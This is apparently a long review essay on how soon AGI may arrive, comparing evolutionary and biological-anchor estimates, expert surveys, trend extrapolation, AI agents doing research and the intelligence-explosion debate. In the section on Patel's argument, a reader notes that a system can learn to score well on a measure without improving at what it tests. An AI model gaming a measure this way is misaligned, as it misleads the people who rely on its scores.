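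Whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether its evolution is easy or hard, so this finding is not evidence for either. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. Easy evolution would produce about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers, which would outweigh almost any evidence that evolution is hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to settling a biological question with so little reference to biology.

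Even on the first view, intelligent animals outside our own lineage provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because the selection effect only guarantees whatever our own ancestors needed. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. This makes it less likely that memory, learning and tool use took extraordinary luck.

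The luck could still have come earlier, since the worm already had a nervous system and nervous systems may have evolved only once. It could also have come later, between crow-level and human-level abilities. No other living species has reached human-level abilities, though people may have prevented that by taking over the planet first.

Yudkowsky's argument from the similarity of human and chimpanzee brains concerns the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence. The two lines separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is about 1% of the time since the first nervous systems. That suggests the last stretch was short, but observers were bound to find that evolution had succeeded in it, whether or not success was likely.

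Katja Grace's *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) gives another reason not to infer difficulty from similarity. Grace compares the small differences between human brains to the differences between rocket cars in a yard, some of which barely move. Repairing a slow one might take an afternoon, because somebody has already designed a fast car and this one just has a broken fuel tank. Building the first car to reach that same low speed took centuries of engineering. The analogy is weaker for chimpanzees, whose brains aren't broken human brains, but two finished products can still look alike when the step between them was hard to find.

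Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing it would take to rerun evolution. They put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10<sup>25</sup> and imagined simulating a billion years of their activity in one year. This would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron had to be. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10<sup>16</sup>, and they calculated that another century of Moore's law wouldn't make computers fast enough.

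Training compute has since grown much faster than Moore's law because companies have spent much more on it. The low end of the range adds up to about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> operations over the year, about 600 billion times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach that total in about 17 years, but nobody could pay for that much growth without far cheaper chips.

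Engineers simulating evolution wouldn't have to copy its wasteful parts, such as the long contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought that leaving these out might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good basis for choosing among those figures. But simulated animals also need a world to live in. A commenter on *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* guessed that simulating it might take one graphics card for each human-sized creature, or about ten billion cards in total.

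### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons of this kind to forecast AGI. She made several guesses, or "anchors", about how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied with the length of the tasks the system had to learn. The largest was all the computation animals' nervous systems had done during evolution. She then took a weighted average of the guesses and calculated when training runs would become that large.

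If AGI needs *D* times as much computing as the largest model so far, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is log *D*/log *g* years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's February 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten, puts the distance to AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from 2020, it covers that distance in about 22 years, in 2042. Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a median arrival date in the early 2050s.

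Alexander thinks Cotra got the hard parts right. AI did improve mainly through more computing, and she predicted the growth in spending fairly well. Her largest mistake was expecting better methods to improve efficiency by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI later put the figure at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year when it was growing 10.7-fold. At the faster rate, compute grows by twelve orders of magnitude in less than twelve years. When John Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model, it gave 2030.

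Cotra relied mainly on the finding that researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute after seven years, and adjusted that rate downwards. She said she spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her model. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where they have already made most of the possible gains. The newer figure is also uncertain, since current estimates range from twofold to fiftyfold a year.

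*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the whole approach was flawed, not just one input. Over 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose computation has no obvious connection with how people became intelligent. Alexander had replied that the extreme anchors cancel out and leave a sensible one in the middle. His critic compares this to an economist whose growth forecast looks reasonable only because a chance of the Second Coming offsets a chance of alien contact. Averaging estimates helps when they measure the same thing with random errors, but not when they have nothing to do with the answer.

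Jennifer Lin, in *Biological Anchors external review*, questions whether the evolutionary anchor is even an upper limit. A computer could try as many designs as evolution did and still fail to find an AGI if researchers don't know how to describe a set of designs that contains one and can be searched efficiently. Choosing that set might take insight.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had kept Cotra's forecast at a respectable date, and that if she had used a better figure for efficiency, she would have adjusted another input to compensate. Alexander replied that she had used practically the only study available. The reader pointed out that Cotra changed about five other inputs when she later moved her estimate to 2040, so she could have reached a different answer earlier.

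Alexander counts it in the model's favour that the corrected version matches what people in the field now expect. That is a weak test, since those people may be wrong as well. The model estimates how long it will take to get big enough computers, and assumes that somebody will then know how to use them. That is roughly the hypothesis that computing power is the main limit.

### Asking experts how far there is to go

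Hanson asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years, which they were well placed to judge. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), several people with twenty years' experience said about 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Hanson concluded that AGI was probably at least a century away. AI Impacts lists individual answers, including 5% for analogical reasoning from Melanie Mitchell and 10% for knowledge representation from Murray Shanahan.

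A larger survey in 2016 asked a similar question and got very different results. According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the answers implied 36 more years for all respondents and 142 for those with at least twenty years in their subfield. Two thirds of respondents thought progress was accelerating.

This estimate depends heavily on whether progress is accelerating. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance in twenty years. At a constant pace, the other 90% will take 180 years. If the pace has been doubling every decade and continues to do so, it will take just under thirty.

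Hanson's question also assumes that researchers can judge the whole distance, though none of them has seen the end of it, and that each subfield has to progress separately. But language models later improved at analogies, common sense and translation together, mostly without the methods that specialists in those subfields had developed.

Other surveys cover methods. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report that included one. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Most therefore lacked access to the largest models.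 Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the section on robots and other embodied AI, for instance, and AAAI (2025) warns of bias from this self-selection.

Even if the 76% are right, AGI may need only one modest new idea, or an idea that thousands of people could have.

### Surveys that ask for a date

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, discuss the largest survey of AI researchers, which had 2,778 respondents in 2023. The respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. But for the full automation of labour, the same researchers' date was 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how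 people react to the wording. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI more precisely. The system has to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. Between April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median year for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions, is 2047.

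People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. If there is a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, its arrival doesn't become more likely than not until around 2057 or 2058.

The experts have forecast some shorter-term questions poorly. In an earlier survey round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

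Other forecasters have done better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters in its previous survey were about right on benchmark scores for 2025. Their median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is little reason to trust that date, because Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Although the two groups expect similar scores next year, they disagree about how much work will remain once scores are high.

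The wording of a question can greatly change estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) criticises how the institute framed one of its questions, and cites the institute's own 2023 finding that rewording a question changed estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

An expert's predicted date for artificial general intelligence combines every kind of difficulty. An expert who says 2050 may expect a long wait for a brilliant idea, thirty years of routine engineering or a shortage of electricity, and we can seldom tell which from the surveys.

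### Extrapolating measured trends

The last approach extends a trend until it reaches some target. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of methods threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which the report rounds down to ten. If the trend lasts until the end of the decade, effective compute will be about 1,000 times what it was in 2026.

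A similar calculation works for METR's time horizons. If the 27-hour horizon of November 2026 keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in autumn 2028. With the older doubling time of seven months, it would reach that length in mid-2030.

Small differences in a growth rate lead to very large differences over time. Genewein and colleagues warn that each of their three factors is uncertain and that the errors compound. In ten years, effective compute will be about ten million times larger if it grows fivefold a year, and about ten trillion times larger if it grows twentyfold.

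Some of these trends can't last. If Meta's spending on equipment, roughly $70 billion in 2025, grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the output of the world economy by 2034. Spending on computers will therefore grow more slowly within the next few years, and progress will have to come more from better methods and cheaper chips. Growth in the number of researchers has limits too.

More fundamentally, nobody knows which point on the trend corresponds to AGI. Genewein and colleagues say that capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or that each equal step might require ten times as much compute as the last. A thousandfold increase would transform AI in the first case and add three steps in the second. Time horizons are easier to interpret, but a model that can finish a year's worth of programming may still be unable to choose a good research question.

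Alexander argues that extrapolation could work even if language models stop improving short of AGI. Companies would then try alternatives researchers had already proposed, and after a few months of confusion, progress would resume from where it had stopped, at about the same rate. He notes that effective compute kept growing predictably through the arrival of reasoning models. But reasoning models were an addition to the transformer, and no company has yet replaced the transformer at today's scale, so his estimate of a few months is a guess.

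Genewein and colleagues attribute the improvement in efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than to breakthroughs like the transformer. If they are right, more of the same ordinary work should continue the improvement. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain up to 2023 came from the transformer, anyone who extends the trend is assuming either that the transformer will yield further gains or that someone will find another idea as good.

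### The five approaches compared

The results differ by decades, partly because the approaches measure different things:

| Approach | Inputs | Result | Main weakness | Difficulty it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting missing ideas | Number of ideas and the age of the last comparable one | Median wait of 9 years for one idea, about 22 for two | The choice of comparable idea largely decides the answer | Number of missing ideas |
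| Failure so far | Number of failed trials and the chance on the first | 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18% (Davidson) | Ignores partial progress | Calendar time or total effort |
| Evolution and the brain | Computation in nature and growth in effective compute | Early 2050s (Cotra), or 2030 with newer growth rates | The amounts may have nothing to do with what AGI needs | Missing equipment |
| Asking experts | Personal judgement | 2050, if AGI arrives this century (Forecasting Research Institute) | Answers depend heavily on wording | All kinds mixed together |
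| Extending trends | Growth rates and a target | Tasks of a working year between 2028 and 2030 | Nobody knows which level is AGI, or when the trend will end | Time to reach a chosen score |

Almost none of this evidence directly measures how much ability AGI requires. Evolution comes closest, because natural selection produced intelligence without having any ability itself. But it shows only that enough blind search can replace insight, and nobody yet has the computing power for that much search. Surveys of researchers could address this question, but so far they have mostly collected forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It would be useful to ask researchers how many of their colleagues could have made the last important advance in their subfield within a year of when it appeared. If most said "hundreds", that would be better evidence about the need for genius than another median forecast date.

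## What AI systems doing research show

AI companies now give research work to AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. This is the closest thing to an experiment on whether research needs genius, because a company can test a model's ability, run thousands of copies of it, and vary the model and the number of copies separately. A laboratory can't do this with people, since any 1,000 researchers it hires will differ in ability and may include a genius it hasn't recognized.

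If adding more agents with ordinary judgement keeps producing progress on a problem, the problem needs effort more than exceptional talent. If the agents all get stuck at one step and a few copies of a better model get past it, that step requires a minimum level of ability.

AI agents are an imperfect substitute for ordinary researchers because their abilities are uneven. An agent is trained on far more text than any person could read and doesn't get bored, yet it may judge a research proposal worse than a good graduate student would. Its success can show that a problem didn't need exceptional judgement, but not that it could be solved without exceptional memory or patience. Most agents also work under human direction, in some cases from the best researchers in the field.

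### Patel's argument from mathematics

In November 2026 Patel argued that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

He changed his mind because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 the leading models could solve almost no problems from a high school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

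Patel thinks AI succeeds in mathematics by being very persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and that AI research rewards these strengths even more. Mathematicians often value a proof for the theory it leads to, because they want to understand their subject, while AI companies want a recipe that trains a better model even if nobody can explain why it works. Working through thousands of minor questions would therefore do little for mathematics but a lot for AI. His main example is the transformer, whose inventors mostly combined ideas that other researchers already had.

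The argument also depends on measurable targets. Cindy Wu, a reader, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work of making AGI, because a system can learn to score well without getting better at what the measure was meant to test. Patel replied that pretraining already has such a measure, the model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. For other kinds of systems, he suggested measuring how quickly they master an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that had read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

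These measures aren't equally useful. Prediction error takes little compute to check, but it favours systems that resemble today's. A new kind of system might predict text badly at first but learn much better from experience, and anyone who kept only what lowered the error would discard it. The video game test avoids this problem, but it's slower and its results are noisier. The relativity test would need a whole training run for each answer, so nobody could use it to compare thousands of small changes.

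Patel accepts that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can't edit his videos. His argument requires only that AI become very good at AI research, because better learning methods tend to help with many tasks at once. But he assumes that the remaining steps to AGI resemble past ones. Someone who thinks AGI needs a genius can accept his account of the transformer and still expect a later step to require one.

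### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

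The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. After October 2025, Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the rest of the case.

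METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy them more machines, and some of the gain then comes from the machines. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

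(labour)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

If both inputs double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once research compute is counted.

In the same model, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double progress without more compute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speed-up at about fivefold, and Anthropic has suggested it's far higher. These are all guesses about how well labour can substitute for experiments.

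Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, when agents could do very little research, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. One good method apparently nearly doubled the pace. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the 2024 acceleration can't explain the later one, but another new method could.

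A controlled trial can separate these causes better. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer model, Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI could be larger, because the comparison group also had a model. But the task had a single, easily measured goal that the participants had not chosen.

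Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes an attempt to measure how much of the company's research AI does. As of August 2026, Claude models led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude studied how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. None of the work was fully autonomous.

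A model graded work done by models from the same family, so the figure needs an outside check. The figure also counts kinds of task without showing how much each contributes to progress. If the remaining 74% includes every decision about what to try next, the figure is compatible with the view that exceptional people are necessary. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

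Even so, METR's estimate suggests a limit on how much of the work needs genius. If AI by itself made research 1.8 times as fast without affecting the work that only exceptional people could do, that work can't have taken more than about 56% of the original time, because all the research together now takes only that long. If research became only 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the gain, the limit rises to 81%. This calculation assumes that tasks are done one after another, and it can't rule out a future step that AI doesn't speed up.

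### Why faster research may not mean faster progress

Benchmarks may exaggerate the change at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the apparent acceleration. METR is also uncertain how far results on well-specified tasks carry over to broader abilities.

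AI can also make researchers more productive without speeding up progress, if the problems are getting harder. Suppose each new improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as it did a year ago, and AI lets each researcher do 1.5 times as much. Progress then continues at the same pace, whereas without AI it would have slowed by a third. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic considers more powerful AI essential just to maintain the current pace. If so, AI could be contributing to research even while the trend stays steady, but a steady trend would still count against the idea that automated research is already producing runaway progress.

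### Good ideas and good judgement

When a quick test can pick out the best idea, agents can beat people without being better researchers on average. As an invented example, suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a typical human idea is one standard deviation better than a typical agent's. The best of 30 human ideas will be about 3.0 standard deviations above the agents' average, and the best of 1,000 agent ideas will be about 3.2 above. Generating more ideas can therefore make up for weaker judgement, as long as somebody can test all 1,000 and the test identifies the best one.

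When ideas can't be tested quickly, researchers have to judge them in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures this skill in models by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

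With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. Even the best result might therefore be largely luck, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model judges proposals badly. The labels are also experts' opinions, which people agree with only about three quarters of the time, so some labels may be wrong. But other abilities kept improving between August and November, and these results show no sign that judgement of proposals improved with them.

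Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test that supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own research, and none met its standard for employees. However, METR found that newer models had become borderline acceptable at designing tests, which is a small sign of progress.

This weakness matters more when experiments are expensive. A laboratory can simply test both of two proposals if each test costs $10,000, but it needs someone who can choose well between them if each test takes a $100 million training run. Agents with poor taste could therefore make rapid progress on small models and much slower progress on ideas whose value is visible only at full scale, unless they learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

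### What ten thousand agents add

OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes shows how much effort a company can now apply to one problem. In Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop reasoning models, discusses the system behind it. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Patel calculates that one person thinking full-time would need 4,000 years to produce that many tokens, which is about five months of human work for each agent.

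Brown says that companies use many agents mainly because one would take too long. Several agents working at once are less efficient than one that thinks for longer, since no agent has all of the others' findings. He also says there isn't yet good science on how well this works with so many agents.

Naam reviews the existing experiments and finds that adding agents often helps a system solve a problem sooner, but does much less to help it solve harder problems. On hard problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion usually assume far larger gains than these experiments show.

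Probability explains why this could happen. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance for one agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | Almost certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
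| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding agents helps a lot with problems that are just out of reach, but hardly at all with much harder ones. The last row shows a true ability threshold. The row above it looks almost the same, so an experiment with 10,000 agents couldn't show whether a step needs genius or a billion ordinary attempts.

Real agents can do worse than the table suggests because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, or better because they can share partial results. They are much better suited to research where each small improvement helps on its own than to research where nothing works until every part is right.

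OpenAI's own figures also show diminishing returns. Patel reports that the top tenth of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Naam notes that the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold, so each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments on average. The extra tokens may have made the experiments better, and a shortage of computers may have limited how many OpenAI could run. These figures therefore don't measure useful discoveries, but they are a good reason not to treat heavy AI use as progress.

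Naam admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and that agents may learn to divide work better. He expects sustained self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs, and doubts that more copies of today's models will supply them. His position is close to the view that exceptional ability is necessary, though he doesn't say the ability has to be human.

Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" obscures the same question. Each member of his imagined country is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner. If such a country built AGI, we would learn what a million geniuses can do, but very little about what a million competent researchers can do.

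### Did the mathematical results come from search or insight?

No mathematician had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, despite a prize offered since 2000, so it seemed to require extremely high ability. The solution by itself doesn't show whether the problem only needed more work than people had done, or whether AI has become better than any person at this kind of thinking.

Patel credits AI with hundreds of important results on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to settle, whereas in 2023, he says, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. Earlier in 2026, when AI solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, sceptics could still reply that perhaps nobody had seriously tried those problems, or that a similar solution was already in print.

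Patel concedes that AI's successes have tended to be results such as counterexamples, which disprove a general claim by finding one case where it fails. Counterexamples seem to be the kind of result best suited to search, because a machine can generate candidates and check each one. If he is right about the pattern, there is some reason to suspect that these successes came mostly from search.

But whether a result is a proof or a counterexample doesn't reliably show how a system found it. Finding a counterexample can take insight, because there may be too many candidates to check without a good guess about where to look. A system can also search for a proof by trying many combinations of known theorems while a program rejects every invalid step. Human mathematicians, too, have often spent months ruling out other ideas before a sudden one comes to them.

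Judgement and search work together, since better judgement reduces the amount of search needed. Suppose a proof has twenty steps, with ten plausible choices at each. There are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, far too many to try. A system with good enough judgement to narrow each choice to two would have about a million left, or roughly 100 for each of 10,000 agents. Both judgement and search would then have contributed to the proof, and it wouldn't be clear which to credit with finding it.

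Reports of AI discoveries can also mislead because companies seldom announce their failures. The mathematician Terence Tao discussed this selection bias in an interview with Patel. Testing AI systems on a list of problems chosen in advance would reduce the bias, because the results would include failures. But the list would contain only questions that people had already asked and had stated precisely enough to answer.

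In an essay that Patel quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that AI systems are starting to automate proof, but finds "very little evidence that they can ask powerful questions" or discover profound new fields. Inventing group theory, the study of symmetry, gave mathematicians a new way to think about many problems, including some that nobody had yet posed. Solving an existing problem, even a famous one, doesn't necessarily do that.

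Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability, so it may be able to improve AI without it too. That's persuasive for steps where researchers already know what to measure, but less so if AGI needs an idea more like group theory, one that changes what researchers are trying to do. Continual learning might be either kind of problem. Researchers can measure how much a network forgets, but they may not be able to work out from those measurements what sort of system would learn as people do.

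The lack of evidence that AI can found a new field is only weak evidence that it can't, because mathematicians may need decades to discover whether a new concept is profound. Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed with Patel how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. AI systems have been solving major problems for only a few months, which is too short a time for anyone to have seen most of the value of a new concept from one of them.

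Several experiments could help to separate search from insight:

- Companies could publish how often a model solved a problem across all its attempts. One success in 10,000 would suggest search, while success in most attempts would suggest that the model understood something the field had missed.
- Researchers could give a weaker model much more computing power. If it eventually found the same proof, the better model had mainly saved effort.
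- Mathematicians could record which AI-generated ideas later helped with unrelated problems, since a lucky combination of theorems is less likely to do so than a new concept.
- A laboratory could train a model only on text from before June 2017, give it the equipment of that time and ask it to improve machine translation. If thousands of mediocre agents invented the transformer, the idea didn't need genius.

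The last experiment would be the most relevant to AGI. It would be expensive, and researchers would have to keep later ideas out of the training text and the instructions. One success would not show whether future steps are harder, but it would be much better evidence than arguments about what somebody could have invented in 2015.

### When AI supplies the genius

If Patel is right that AI will soon match the best human researchers, AGI may arrive quickly whether or not it requires genius, so an observer couldn't tell from the outcome whether genius was necessary. Companies could run as many copies of these AI researchers as their computers allowed, and the copies would supply both plenty of ordinary effort and any rare ability that a remaining step required.

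A better AI system doing research might take a step that no living person could. Someone could reply that ordinary effort was still enough, because competent people built the system. That is true only if building it didn't depend on an exceptional idea, so the same dispute arises over how the system was built.

The order of events may help settle whether AGI requires genius. If AGI arrived while AI agents were still no better at judging research than ordinary professionals, and no exceptional person was directing them, genius would have been unnecessary. If agents surpassed the best human researchers first, nobody would know whether people could have finished the work without them.

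Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological forecast in 2020 and now works at METR, thinks the transition may already be under way. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is AI making progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judges from METR's report that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

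Whether AI self-improvement compounds depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of this feedback loop, each gain leads to another *k* times as large, and the gains add up to 1/(1 − *k*) times the first. If *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, as Naam's estimate would imply, self-improvement adds only 11% to 25% to the original gain. If *k* reaches 1, the gains no longer shrink. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so Naam's estimate may soon need revising.

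Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance that a rapid intelligence explosion happens within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040. In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50% and says he thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

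Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what better AI researchers could do without more machines. Kokotajlo expects them to improve methods enough to make up for limited compute and data. Each generation would then use the same computers much more efficiently, and these gains would continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks this is possible, but he doesn't think the evidence justifies giving it a high probability.

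Erdil's doubt is therefore about computers and data more than about human genius. Even a brilliant AI researcher may have to wait for an experiment to finish, and 10,000 copies of that researcher would have to share the same computers. He still expects rapid progress, and predicts that during 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
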